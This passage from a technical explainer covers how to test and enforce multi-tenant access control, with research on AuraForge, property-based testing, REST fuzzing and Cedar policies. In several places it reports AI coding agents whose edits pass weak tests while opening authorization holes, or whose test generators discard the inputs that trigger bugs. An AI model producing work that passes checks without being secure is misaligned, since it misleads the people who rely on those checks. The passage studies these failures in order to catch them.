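A guard is the code that performs a check. Liu and colleagues point out that developers can fix the same missing check in several valid ways. They can add a condition to the database query, write a new function in the business logic, or call an existing helper where the request arrives. A test for a particular guard, such as one that requires every invoice route to call a helper named `check_company`, would reject the first two repairs.

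The presence of a guard also doesn't show that it works. In some of the 30 flaws that Duarte and colleagues studied, a check was present but tested the wrong person or object. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used code scanners, have authorization rules that look for a framework's usual guards. They detected none of the 30 flaws, although Semgrep reported 6,398 findings in the vulnerable versions.

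The rule for complete mediation depends on where the program makes its decisions, so it can supplement the other rules but not replace them. The other rules should test effects: whether the other company's text appears in the reply, or whether its record has changed. Liu and colleagues avoided judging attacks by the general look of the reply, because that method is brittle for reads and often wrong for writes, where a program can return an error after changing the record.

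### How AuraForge writes and checks its tests

*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much this approach helps. The AuraForge system writes security tests for training coding agents, starting from flaws that developers have already found and fixed.

One AI agent reads the public record of the flaw without seeing the program's code. It writes an invariant, stated as an effect that must always hold, and a list of attack variants, which are ways to break the invariant through different entry points and inputs. It also lists differences between correct programs that the tests should ignore, such as the format of the output. It doesn't list possible defences, because naming one would steer the tests towards it.

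A second agent then writes tests for every variant, working in a runnable copy of the vulnerable program. It may apply and remove the historical fix to see how the test results change, but it may not copy the fix's details into the tests. Finally, AuraForge runs the tests on fresh copies of the vulnerable and fixed programs, outside the agent's control. AuraForge accepts the tests only if at least one fails on the vulnerable program and passes on the fixed one. Both runs must also finish without technical errors, so a program that fails to start never counts as a detected flaw.

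Wang and colleagues compared these tests with the ones that human maintainers had written for the same flaws. They used 2,450 working solutions that coding agents had produced for 347 tasks, and classed 635 solutions as secure and 1,815 as vulnerable.

| | Human-written tests | AuraForge's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Secure solutions wrongly rejected, all flaws | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| Vulnerable solutions detected, all flaws | 98.3% | 98.6% |
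| Secure solutions wrongly rejected, authentication and authorization only | 10 of 75 | 4 of 75 |
| Vulnerable solutions missed, authentication and authorization only | 5 of 420 | 3 of 420 |

Wang and colleagues report an 83.23% cut in false positives, from 16.7% to 2.8%, across many kinds of flaw. The evidence is much weaker for authentication and authorization, where the cut is 60% but the count only fell from ten to four. The comparison also could not count mistakes that both sets of tests made, because the researchers assumed the verdict was correct whenever the two sets agreed, which they did on 93% of the solutions.

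Most of the human tests' false positives support the argument for testing effects. In 68 of 106 cases, the test checked for some detail of the historical fix that was unnecessary for security, such as the wording of an error message. On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the human tests rejected every secure solution. Wang and colleagues found that 87% of AuraForge's test suites mainly checked for the attack's effect, compared with 48% of the human suites. That difference only partly explains the false positives. Where both suites checked effects, the human ones still rejected 12.7% of secure solutions and AuraForge's 3.1%, because a single unnecessary detail can make an otherwise good test reject a secure solution.

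In 14 of AuraForge's 25 misses, the test could not observe the vulnerable behaviour, sometimes because it had replaced the vulnerable step with a stand-in. A test of access rules should therefore run against the real decision point and a real database.

The attack variants helped in a case from Sentry, an error-monitoring service. When somebody logged in through a company's identity provider with the email address of an existing account, Sentry offered to link the new login to that account but didn't check that the person confirming the link owned the account. The human-written test covered only an attacker who was not logged in. Four solutions by coding agents passed it by checking that somebody was logged in, much like the edit to "read invoice". AuraForge's tests also covered an attacker logged in to a different account, and all four solutions failed them.

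A team that writes rules in advance has no known flaw or official fix to work from. It can still run the final check by removing the code that compares companies from a scratch copy of the invoicing service and confirming that the test fails.

### Giving every denial a matching permission

AuraForge's tests for Sentry also checked that the rightful owner could still link a login. This rules out code that refuses everybody, like some of the patches in BAC-BENCH. *On Properties of Policy-Based Specifications* (Margheri, Pugliese and Tiezzi, 2015) defines an object as confidential, with respect to a group of people and a set of actions, if nobody in the group can perform any of those actions on it, and as available if everybody in the group can perform all of them. Code that refuses everybody satisfies every statement of confidentiality, so each one needs a statement of availability next to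 it.

A test that access is denied is best paired with a test that access is allowed, with only one difference between them. If the first checks that an accountant at company A cannot read company B's invoice, the second should check that an accountant at company B can. The pair also guards against a broken test, because a request might be denied only because the invoice does not exist, the test user's password has expired or the server is down.

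| Rule | Must fail | Must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant isolation | A's accountant reads B's invoice | B's accountant reads the same invoice |
| Denial by default | A viewer uses a route reserved for accountants | An accountant at the same company uses it |
| Complete mediation | The nightly job reads an invoice without a decision | The job gets a decision and sends each company its own invoices |
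| No self-promotion | A viewer saves a profile with `role: admin` added | The viewer saves a new phone number |
| Public routes | An anonymous caller opens "read invoice" | An anonymous caller opens the login page |
| Field-level secrecy | A viewer's reply contains bank details | An accountant's reply contains them |

Such a pair could have caught the other faulty repair in OpenEMR. Before the repair, patients could open other people's appointments by changing a number in the request. The official repair searched for the requested appointment in the patient's own list and treated its position as a yes-or-no answer. Positions start at 0, which PHP treats as "no", so the program denied patients access to the first appointment on their own list. According to Liu and colleagues, this mistake lasted almost two years. A test with a patient who had only one appointment would have revealed it at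 once.

The permissions have to come from the intended policy, not from what the code allows today. If the team required every currently allowed request to keep working, it could never close a security hole. The program's ordinary tests might not supply these permissions either. Liu and colleagues note that web applications' own tests rarely cover the routes and roles involved in a given flaw.

### How far a few forms go

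Near and Jackson offer the best evidence that a short list of rules can cover many applications. They defined seven patterns of acceptable access, under which users may control what they own, anyone may read public objects, and everything else requires a login. Stored permissions and stored roles can grant further access, users may update their own profiles, and administrators may do anything. Their tool, Space, reported any access that the code allowed but no pattern did.

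To use Space, someone had to specify which of the application's data types correspond to users, owned objects and so on. This took the researchers 15 to 25 minutes per application. Space then ran the code with symbols in place of actual data to work out the conditions under which the code would reveal or change each item. A second program, the Alloy Analyzer, searched for a situation that met those conditions but matched none of the patterns.

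Near and Jackson tried this on the 50 most-watched Ruby on Rails applications on GitHub. In the 30 that had some access control, Space examined about 1,150 ways of reading or changing data and reported 33 distinct problems. The analysis took no more than about a minute per application. Of the reported problems, 23 were real, previously unknown bugs in eight applications, and 10 were false alarms. Ten of the bugs came from a missing login check and five from a missing ownership check. The others involved stored permissions (three), user profiles (three) and objects that should not have been public (two).

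Many of the 50 applications were abandoned or toy projects, so the result may not carry over to large commercial systems. All ten false alarms came from fields that followed different rules from the rest of their record. The catalogue could not express such rules, which is a reason to treat field-level secrecy as a separate form. The same limitation would probably hide self-promotion wherever a program stores the role as a field in the user's own profile.

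The catalogue also misses mistakes in policies that are stricter than its patterns. Near and Jackson's example is a shop that forbids even administrators from seeing saved credit card numbers. They looked for such policies in the 30 applications and found none, but did not consider that enough to generalise from.

Space searched imaginary situations with up to eight objects of each type, but all 23 bugs appeared in situations with three or fewer. Test data for rules like these can therefore start with two companies that each have a few users and invoices.

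## Testing the rules with generated users and requests

A property-based test of tenant isolation fills the invoicing service with random companies, users and invoices, sends it random requests, and looks for one that breaks the rule. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced this kind of testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis is a similar tool for Python. With either tool, the programmer writes the rule and a generator, which produces the random data. The tool then runs the test many times and tries to reduce any failure to a small example.

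### One test, step by step

The generator first creates two or three companies. Each has a viewer, an accountant, an admin and up to five invoices with random amounts, dates and statuses. The generator then draws up a sequence of up to 20 requests, choosing a caller, a route and an invoice for each. Some callers are anonymous. For each generated case, the test does this:

```
restore the database to its starting state
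create the companies, users and invoices
for each request (caller, route, invoice):
    before = all stored rows of companies other than the caller's
    reply  = send the request to the running service
    after  = those companies' rows, read again from the database
    fail if reply contains another company's marker
    fail if after differs from before
```

A marker is a unique piece of text that the test plants in an invoice.

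The test sends sequences of requests because some mistakes appear only after particular earlier events. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a photo-sharing program in which anyone may follow a public account immediately. A test put pairs of accounts through six different histories and then had one account follow the other, which worked in five cases. In the sixth, the follower had asked while the other account was private, and the program kept that request pending after the account became public. That mistake wrongly denied access, but old state can also wrongly grant it. For example, an accountant who moves from company A to company B might keep a login session that still lists company A.

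Random requests are only useful if the test has an expected decision to compare with the result. Bertolino, Daoudagh and colleagues (2018), in *An automated model-based test oracle for access control systems*, point out that many methods for generating access requests don't supply one. Their oracle derives each expected decision from the written policy. Another method they describe sends the request to several policy engines and uses the most common answer. Both can detect an engine that applies a policy incorrectly, but neither can detect a policy that allows something the owners never wanted. Tenant isolation is a rule set by the owners, and it provides the expected decision for every request that crosses from one company to another.

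### Telling a leak from a harmless reply

Liu and colleagues distinguish read-based violations, which disclose data, from write-based violations, which create, change or delete it. The test needs a separate oracle for each type because a reply's general appearance can be misleading.

For reads, the test searches each reply for markers. If company B's marker appears in a reply to company A, the text must have come from B's record, so nobody has to interpret the rest of the reply. This works only if the marker never appears in A's requests. An invoice number would be a poor marker because the reply "invoice 512 not found" repeats the number the caller typed. Giving every field its own marker also shows which field leaked.

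Searching for markers can miss data that the program has transformed. If A's dashboard adds B's invoices to its total, the reply reveals something about B without containing any of B's text. A compressed file or a scanned image can also hide a marker. The matching permission test, in which B's own accountant opens the invoice, should therefore confirm that the marker appears.

For writes, the test reads the stored rows directly from the database, because the service's responses could come from an outdated cache. The test compares all the other companies' rows, not just the invoice in the request, so it also catches a route such as "archive all invoices" that changes other companies' rows. If the service passes work to a background job, the test has to wait for the job to finish, or it will read the rows before they change.

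### Starting afresh and shrinking a failure

Each test case must start from the same state. If one case deletes invoice 512 and the next tries to read it as a user from another company, the service returns "not found" and the test passes, even though the security hole is still there. A test can also fail when there is no hole, because an earlier case moved the user into the company that owns the invoice. Liu and colleagues note that access flaws depend on login sessions, role settings and the initial contents of the database, so restoring only the invoices isn't enough.

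The tool also needs a clean start to shrink a failing case. Suppose a case with three companies, nine users and 12 invoices fails at the fourteenth of its 20 requests. The tool removes something, runs the smaller case from the beginning, and keeps the change if the test still fails. It drops the six requests that never ran, then the 13 that came before the failure. Next it removes the third company, and then the users and invoices that played no part. Finally, it tries simpler values, such as a viewer instead of an admin and an amount of zero. For the agent's edit, this leaves one viewer at company A, one invoice at company B and one request to "read invoice".

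If the hole affects only archived invoices, the failure disappears when the tool changes the status to "open". The tool then keeps "archived" in the final example, so the developer knows where to look.

Shrinking a failing test takes more care when the rule compares two runs. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) tested a simulated processor that tracks which of its data are secret. Each test ran two programs that differed only in their secret data. Shrinking the programs separately would soon introduce other differences and make the comparison meaningless, so the tool shrank both in the same way at the same time. For one bug, failing programs typically had 20 to 40 instructions, and the smallest version had four.

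### How many requests it takes

The agent's edit to "read invoice" opened three of the 84 cells. If the generator chooses evenly among the cells, each request has a 3 in 84, or 1 in 28, chance of revealing the hole. If each request has chance $p$ and the requests are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ requests finds the hole is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 1/28$ and $n = 100$, that comes to about 97%.

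Now suppose the hole affects only archived invoices, and one generated invoice in 50 is archived. The chance that a request exposes the hole falls to 1 in 1,400, so 100 requests expose it only about 7% of the time. The team can send more requests or change the generator.

| What the generator does | Chance per request | Found within 100 requests | Requests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hole affects all invoices, even choice of cells | 1 in 28 | 97.4% | 83 |
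| Hole affects archived invoices, 1 in 50 archived | 1 in 1,400 | 6.9% | about 4,200 |
| The same hole, half of invoices archived | 1 in 56 | 83.5% | 167 |
| The same, with callers only from other companies | 1 in 24 | 98.6% | 71 |
| The same hole, no invoices archived | 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

Making half the invoices archived cuts the number of requests needed by a factor of 25. The team can do this without suspecting archived invoices in particular, by giving every value of every status field a similar share, however rare that value is in real data.

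This helps less when a hole depends on several conditions. Suppose a hole affects only invoices that are archived, in a foreign currency and marked as disputed. If each condition is true of one invoice in 50, a request has a 1 in 3.5 million chance of finding the hole. If each is true of half the invoices, the chance is 1 in 224, and at least one of 100 requests will find the hole about 36% of the time.

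These figures are estimates, because requests in the same sequence share companies and invoices and aren't fully independent. For example, if a sequence has no archived invoice, all 20 of its requests will miss the hole. The team can get closer to the calculated chances by using many short sequences instead of a few long ones, but it still needs some long ones to catch mistakes that depend on what happened earlier in the sequence.

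### Weak generators

To measure how much the generator matters, Hriţcu and colleagues planted six bugs in their simulated processor, one at a time, and recorded how long random testing took to find each. The bugs were in tracking secret information rather than in access control, but the generator matters when testing access control too.

Their simplest generator chose instructions at random and missed two of the six bugs within the five-minute limit. Most of its programs crashed immediately, 74% of them by trying to take a value from an empty store. The average program completed fewer than one instruction.

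Their best generator ran each program while writing it, avoided adding instructions that would crash, and found all six bugs. For one of them, the average time to detection fell from 83 seconds to less than a millisecond, although the hardest bug still took 1.2 seconds. The generator ran only about 3,300 tests per second, compared with 24,100 for the simplest one, so the number of tests is a poor measure of how well a campaign finds bugs.

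A web test can fail in the same way. If the generator makes up invoice numbers, the service will return "not found" for nearly every request before it checks the caller's company. The generator should choose from invoices that exist and fill in the other fields with values the service accepts.

Hriţcu and colleagues at first compared the two runs only at the end. They then wrote a stricter rule that started from any state and compared the runs after a single step. With small starting states, the test found every bug in under 20 milliseconds on average. The invoicing test could apply the same approach by writing unusual records directly into the database and checking after every request. This can raise false alarms about states that the service could never reach, such as an invoice that belongs to no company.

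The to-do list application from the first section has its rules written in Cedar, a language that has had one of the longest random-testing campaigns in access control. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers at Amazon Web Services test the engine that evaluates Cedar policies. They spend six hours a day on each of several targets, and most targets receive millions of inputs. Many of the tests give the same input to the production engine and a simpler reference version, and any disagreement counts as a bug.

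Cedar's main generator first creates a schema, which lists the kinds of user and object and their attributes. It then creates users and objects that fit the schema, and finally policies and requests that refer to them. If Cedar's engineers had generated policies, users and requests separately, most policies would have referred to things that didn't exist. A second generator allows mistakes in the policies' conditions, to test how the engine handles errors. The main generator reached more of the important code and found bugs faster than the second, which the engineers had at first hoped would be enough on its own.

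The campaign found 21 bugs. Ten were disagreements with the reference version, eight came from reading policies and writing them out again, and three were in the component that checks policies for errors in advance. Several of the disagreements involved network addresses, which could matter for a rule that allows access only from the office.

Many generated inputs also reached only the error handling, even when the tests had run every line of the relevant code. In a typical run, 35.5% of the main generator's conditions were simply "true" or "false". The engineers added another generator that cut this share to 9.7%.

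Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the testing missed. For three, the generators didn't produce an input that would trigger the bug. Three more needed malformed input, which the generators didn't make, and the last three were in functions that the tests never called. One of the missed bugs was in the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group, which many access rules depend on.

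This evidence is only about the authorization policy engine. An engine with no bugs will still enforce a policy that lets company A read company B's invoices.

AI agents make similar mistakes when they write generators. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked agents to find them by writing property-based tests from the documentation. In 31% of a sample of the failures, the agent had told the tool to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug. In another 31%, the generator's range of values was too narrow to include those inputs.

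A rule that discards cases can look reasonable. For example, an agent might skip archived invoices to make the test run if they cause an unrelated error in the set-up code. The invoicing test would then belong in the last row of the table above. The team can detect the omission by counting how often each status, role and route appears in the cases that ran, and failing the test if any count is zero.

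### Rules that apply to almost any web service

A fuzzer, a program that sends large numbers of generated inputs, can also check some access rules without information about a service's purpose. In *Checking Security Properties of Cloud Service REST APIs*, Atlidakis and Godefroid wrote four security rules for REST interfaces, which let programs read and change a service's data using standard web operations. They added checks for these rules to a fuzzer and found new security bugs in several Azure and Office 365 services that were already in use. Not all of the rules concern which user has access, however.

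One rule forbids access to anything that a user has deleted. *MINER* (2023) describes how a fuzzer checks this rule by creating an object, deleting it and requesting it again. If the reply is anything other than an error code in the 400s, the fuzzer saves the sequence of requests for a person to examine.

Another of the four rules forbids one user from reaching an object created in another user's space, which is close to tenant isolation. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2026) say in *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* that this rule may be too strict, because administrators and others may have good reasons to open someone else's data. That objection is fair for a tool that has no information about the service, but it doesn't apply when the service's owners have already ruled out such exceptions.

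To avoid false alarms, Sahin and colleagues look for combinations of replies from a service that make little sense under any policy. If a user may not delete an object but may replace it entirely, a check is probably missing. If the service rejects a logged-in user but accepts the same kind of request from an anonymous caller, it probably checks logins only when they are supplied. They turned rules like these into seven test oracles for access and related faults and added them to the fuzzer EvoMaster. The oracles need a machine-readable description of the interface and logins for at least two users. The extended fuzzer, which also tried two kinds of injection attack, was tested on deliberately faulty services and 36 others, and found security problems in several.

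None of the seven oracles would detect the agent's edit to "read invoice", because the edited service would give the same replies as one whose users share all their documents. To distinguish the two services, the fuzzer would need a specification that invoices belong to companies.

Comparing replies is a form of metamorphic testing. The survey *Testing RESTful APIs* (2022) describes metamorphic relations as properties that should hold across several runs of a program. A tester can use one without knowing the right answer to any single request. In the invoicing service, for example, an admin should be able to do whatever a viewer in the same company can do. The agent's edit preserves that relation but breaks the rule that a successful request to read an invoice must fail when a user from a different company sends it.

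### Agents that write the properties

A property-based test seems to find far more faults than an ordinary test. Shukla and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Savitha Ravi and Michael Coblenz, covering 40 Python projects, in which each property-based test detected about 50 times as many deliberately introduced faults as the average ordinary test. The result is about testing in general rather than access control, and it compares single tests even though one property-based test runs many inputs.

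Programmers have used the method less than they might because good properties are hard to think of, but agents can now suggest them. Jing and colleagues report that Maaz and colleagues built an agent in 2025 that read Python packages, wrote properties and investigated the test failures. Only 56% of its reports on 100 popular packages described valid bugs, so a person should approve a property suggested by an agent before a team uses it to block edits.

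On PBT-Bench, the best agent ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found 83.4% of the planted bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, but when Jing and colleagues asked it only for a test that fails, it usually stopped after one bug and found 39.3%. Nearly all of the improvement over that result came from telling it to use Hypothesis and to test everything in the documentation. Shukla and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 5 on the same bugs with rewritten documentation, and their method found 88%.

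These scores are weak evidence about access control. Jing and colleagues chose bugs that a test could trigger without files, network connections or clocks, and they report that real bugs often don't qualify because they depend on a database. A tenant-isolation test needs a database, several logged-in users and usually a network connection.

The main experiment by Shukla and colleagues is closer to the problem. They tested 25 complete applications, including imitations of Slack, GitHub and Discord, that AI agents had written from requirements documents. They used two testing agents, both running on Claude Opus 5. One read the requirements and wrote down its rules before it could look at the code, while the other had only the code.

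| | Requirements first | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Candidate bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this method alone | 56 | 43 |
| Average cost per application | $8.22 | $7.69 |

Together, the two methods found 169 candidate bugs, but only 70 were found by both. A third agent, also running Claude Opus 5, judged which failures were real bugs. Two of the researchers checked 25 of its judgments by hand and agreed with all of them. The difference between the methods' totals, 126 and 113, could easily be due to chance, so the stronger result is that each method found bugs the other missed.

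Of the 99 bugs that only one method found, just 11 were in the category "access control, identity and untrusted content". Even fewer concerned authorization, since the category includes problems such as a program storing a username in a different form from the one it checked.

One bug outside the category shows why the source of a rule matters. In the imitation of Discord, the requirements allowed a member with the right permission to remove another member of equal rank. The program contained this rule twice, once for displaying the "kick" button and once for carrying out the removal, and only the second copy was correct. The agent that had seen only the code noticed that the copies disagreed but proposed changing the correct one. The agent with the requirements identified the right one to change. If the removal code had been too permissive instead, a similar wrong guess could have led an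 agent to loosen the correct copy to match it.

Reading the code is still useful once the rules exist. In a separate experiment, Shukla and colleagues had one agent write its rules from the requirements alone and another from the code alone, and neither could change its rules afterwards. The first found 78 candidate bugs and the second 117. The full method did better partly because its agent could read the code after writing its first rules, add to them, and look for inputs likely to break them. For the invoicing service, the owners' rules should define what counts as a violation, and the agent can search the code for unusual statuses, old routes and other places where one might occur.

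### Flaky tests and running time

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Many teams respond by running a failed test again and accepting the edit if it passes. This is dangerous when the requests are random. In the example with archived invoices, a run of 100 requests finds the hole 7% of the time, so a second run with new requests will pass 93% of the time. The team would conclude that the test was unreliable when it had found a hole.

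The tool should therefore save every failing case and rerun it exactly. If the same failure occurs from a clean start, the violation is real, however many other runs pass. If it doesn't, the likely causes are leftover data, a background job or a dependence on the time of day, and somebody should find out which. When Jing and colleagues reran the tests behind 7,699 verdicts, only two verdicts changed, but those were example-based tests of libraries, with no shared database or background jobs.

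A failure in a random test can also be attributed to the wrong edit. A hole introduced on Monday may go undetected until Thursday, when the test happens to generate an archived invoice while checking someone else's work. To limit this, a team can run a fixed set of cases on every edit and use random tests to search for new failures overnight. The Cedar engineers similarly save a reduced set of inputs from their long random runs and use it to test each code change. These saved inputs have caught mistakes in new features before the daily run could.

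The time needed to test each edit depends mostly on how fast the service replies. Sahin and colleagues expect an ordinary web request to take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds each, the 4,200 requests needed with the poor generator take three and a half minutes, and the 167 needed with the better one take about eight seconds. Restoring the database adds to both times. In Shukla and colleagues' experiment, the typical set of tests written from the requirements took 51 seconds to run, but a few slow sets raised the average to 110 seconds.

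A test that calls the decision point directly can be much faster. Cedar's production engine typically decides a request in about 10 microseconds, so it could make 5,000 decisions in the time the web service takes to answer one request. Such a test would miss a route that never calls the decision point, so the team would still need to send some requests through the whole service. The test also needs a decision point it can call separately, but in the invoicing service the company check is a line inside the "read invoice" route.

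## Moving the rules into a policy language

A test can call the decision point directly only if the decision point is separate code, and a policy language creates that separation. Developers write the access rules in a small dedicated language, keep them in separate files, and have the application call an engine for a decision on each request. In TinyTodo, the to-do application from the first section, one call to the engine replaces the four nested conditions, and that call stays the same when the rules change.

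Cutler and colleagues give three reasons for moving rules out of application code. Nested conditions are easy to get wrong, auditors have to read the application's code to find out who has access, and adding a role requires edits in many places. Coding agents add another reason, because a reviewer can recognise a rule change when it appears in a policy file, whereas the agent's edit to "read invoice" looked like any other line of code. If the policy language is simple enough, a program can also prove a statement about every possible request, including requests for the archived invoices that a random test might never generate.

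### Five places to keep the rules

XACML is a widely used XML-based standard. Its engine can return "permit", "deny", "not applicable" or, if an error occurred, "indeterminate". The policy's author chooses a combining algorithm to settle conflicts between rules, so the same two rules can allow a request under one algorithm and deny it under another. Margheri, Masi and colleagues (2016) write in *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* that XACML's lack of a formally defined meaning makes proofs difficult. They designed FACPL, a similar language with exact definitions, and translated its policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist.

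Rego, the language of the engine Open Policy Agent, can express much more than simple comparisons. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, tried to rewrite 49 Rego policies for Kubernetes, a system that runs software on clusters of computers. Rules that compare one field with one value could express only three of them. Adding rules about every item in a list raised that to 28, and many of the rest needed totals or general text patterns. Those policies govern server configurations, so an invoicing service may need a less expressive language. Because Rego can express so much, teams mostly have to test Rego policies instead of proving things about them.

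Google described its system Zanzibar in 2019, and OpenFGA is one of several open-source systems based on it. These systems store relationships, such as "Ana belongs to the finance group" and "the finance group may edit folder 3", and follow chains of them to decide whether to allow access. This suits applications where users share things. But most of the policy is in the data, and one mistaken relationship can give the wrong people access to a whole folder.

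Row-level security puts the rule in the database, which adds a condition to every query. In PostgreSQL, tenant isolation could look like this:

```
CREATE POLICY same_company ON invoices
  USING (company_id = current_setting('app.company_id')::int);
```

The condition also covers code that nobody remembered to list, such as the nightly export, if that code connects as an ordinary database user. Superusers bypass it, and so does the table's owner by default. The application must also set the right company for each request. If it reuses a connection without resetting the company, one customer can see another's invoices.

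| | Suited to | If no rule applies | What a program can settle in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| XACML | Attribute rules shared by several systems | "Not applicable", and the enforcement point decides | Much, after translation into a formally defined language |
| Cedar | Roles, attributes and relationships in an application | Deny | Whether any request breaks a stated limit |
| Rego | Almost any rule about structured data | Undefined, unless the author sets a default | Little in general |
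| Zanzibar's descendants | Sharing and nested groups | Deny | Who has access under the current relationships |
| Row-level security | Keeping tenants' records apart | No rows | Little in general, because conditions can use most of SQL |

A Rego policy can also return "undefined", and an enforcement point that doesn't treat that result as a denial may let the request through (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, 2026).

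### How Cedar decides

Cedar's designers at Amazon Web Services gave up some expressiveness to make policies fast to evaluate and possible to analyse. In their own comparison on three example applications, Cedar was about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego.

Each rule begins with `permit` or `forbid`, then names the callers, actions and objects it covers, and may add conditions. The invoicing service could include these two:

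```
permit (
  principal in Role::"viewer",
  action == Action::"readInvoice",
  resource
);

forbid (principal, action, resource)
unless { principal.company == resource.company };
```

The `permit` rule lets viewers read invoices, and the `forbid` rule keeps companies apart on every route. For a request $q$, let $A(q)$ be the set of `permit` rules that match it and $F(q)$ the set of `forbid` rules that match it. Then

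$$\text{decision}(q) = \text{allow} \iff A(q) \neq \emptyset \ \text{ and } \ F(q) = \emptyset.$$

If no rule matches, Cedar denies the request. If a `forbid` rule matches, no `permit` rule can override it. Even if an agent added a careless `permit` rule for a new route, a `forbid` rule separating the two companies would still apply.

Cedar also has a validator that checks the rules against the application's schema, which includes the actions that apply to each type of user and object. It rejects rules that contain unknown names, compare text with numbers, or use an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. It also warns about rules that can never apply.

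Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, and proved seven properties of it:

- A matching `forbid` rule always leads to denial.
- A request that matches no `permit` rule is denied.
- Every allowed request matches some `permit` rule.
- The order of the rules and any duplicates make no difference.
- Cedar can skip rules that are irrelevant to a request without changing the decision.
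- Rules that pass the validator raise no type errors.
- Evaluation always finishes.

The attempt to prove these properties exposed four bugs in the validator, one of which could have made it run forever.

The model has 1,673 lines and the production engine 15,693. The proofs apply to the model, and only the random testing described in the previous section links the model to the engine. The component that reads policy files has no model.

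Cedar can translate a particular policy's rules into formulas for an SMT solver. A team can then check whether the policy allows any request in which the caller's company differs from the object's. The solver either produces such a request or proves that there is none. Cutler and colleagues report that checks on their example policies took 75 milliseconds on average.

### A forbid rule that fails open

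Suppose an agent misspells `resource.company` as `resource.compnay` while tidying the `forbid` rule. No object has that attribute, so the rule raises an error whenever Cedar evaluates it. Cedar ignores any rule that raises an error, according to its security guide. The `permit` rule still matches, so viewers can read every company's invoices.

If the service's other `permit` rules also check only roles, the typo wrongly allows 24 of the 84 cells in the grid: 4 for viewers from another company, 8 for accountants and 12 for admins. Tests of the 24 cells that should be allowed still pass. The same typo in a `permit` rule would lock people out, and they would complain.

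The validator would reject the misspelt attribute, but only if somebody runs it. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine does not validate rules when it decides a request, and changing the schema can make previously valid rules raise errors. In Cedar's source code for version 4.11.0, the only way to handle an error is to skip the rule, although according to a comment there, the developers debated other ways.

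A missing value can have the same effect without a typo. *Cedar: Avoiding the cracks* (2023), an article on the blog One Cloud Please, describes a `forbid` rule that blocks an administrative endpoint unless `context.viaAdminNetwork` is true. The application left that field out for outside callers instead of setting it to false, so the rule raised an error for the callers it was meant to stop, and Cedar allowed their requests.

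Checking that an attribute exists prevents the error, but the form of the check matters. Consider an invoice whose company field is missing:

```
// still blocks the request
forbid (principal, action, resource)
unless { resource has company && principal.company == resource.company };

// no longer applies, so the request may succeed
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { resource has company && principal.company != resource.company };
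```

If the schema marks the company as optional, both rules can pass the validator. According to Cedar's design notes, a similar `when` rule has no effect if the attributes are absent.

Even a fully validated policy can raise an error, because the validator does not rule out arithmetic that exceeds the largest number Cedar can store or a reference to an object whose record the application failed to supply. If the invoicing service sends the invoice's number without its record, `resource.company` fails and Cedar skips the `forbid` rule.

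The team can protect itself by running the validator after every change to the rules or the schema. Cedar reports the errors it skips, so the application can deny any request that produces one, as the blog suggests. The team can also repeat the company condition in each `permit` rule, where an error leads to denial.

### What a proof about the rules leaves out

A proof about a policy covers only the decisions that the policy engine makes, so it can't show that every route calls the engine. In DryRun's test, the agents' code checked logins on ordinary requests but not on the WebSocket, and moving that check into Cedar would not have added the missing call.

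The application may also send Cedar the wrong object to check. The article on One Cloud Please gives the example of a rule that lets users redeem any ticket whose `active` attribute is true. Alice's ticket is inactive, but her user account also has an `active` attribute, which is set to true. If the application lets her supply the object's full identifier, she can submit her own account as the ticket, and Cedar will allow the redemption.

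*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) discusses four similar flaws in commercial firewalls and security gateways, none caused by the configured policy. In one Palo Alto Networks product, the management page trusted a header that an attacker could set to appear logged in. In another flaw on the same page, two components interpreted the same web address differently. A Cisco flaw bypassed the fix for a flaw from seven years earlier in the same component.

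Iammongkol and colleagues close part of this gap by generating the enforcement code from a specification. An SMT solver checks that the code accepts exactly the requests that the policy accepts, for every possible input. To make this check feasible, they restrict the language to fixed-length fields and a fixed number of rules, with no wildcards in web addresses. The restricted language can still express the full 420-path access list of OPNsense, an open-source firewall. But the proof assumes that the login system assigned each session the right role.

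That assumption leaves another gap. If the "update my profile" route lets a viewer save the role "admin", the engine will correctly apply the admin rules to an attacker. Cedar's security guide describes a less obvious version, in which a rule grants access to `User::"alice"`, Alice leaves the company, and a new employee gets her username and, with it, her permissions. The guide recommends permanent identifiers that nobody can reuse.

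Tests through the whole service are still needed to check that it uses the rules, even though the solver can show that the rules prevent one company from accessing another's data.

### Properties that survive later additions

Most proofs apply to one finished policy, so the team has to repeat them after each edit. Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, looks for properties that will still hold after anyone adds more rules. Let $Q \supseteq P$ mean that policy $Q$ contains all the rules of $P$ and perhaps others, and let $P \Vdash \varphi$ mean that $P$ has the robust property $\varphi$. For a conditional statement, the definition is

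$$P \Vdash (\varphi \Rightarrow \psi) \iff \text{for every } Q \supseteq P, \text{ if } Q \Vdash \varphi \text{ then } Q \Vdash \psi.$$

Every policy that extends $Q$ also extends $P$, so if the statement holds for $P$, it holds for all later versions that only add rules. There are infinitely many such versions, but Gheorghiu proves that nobody has to examine each one. A program can check the conditional by adding $\varphi$ to the rules and searching for a proof of $\psi$.

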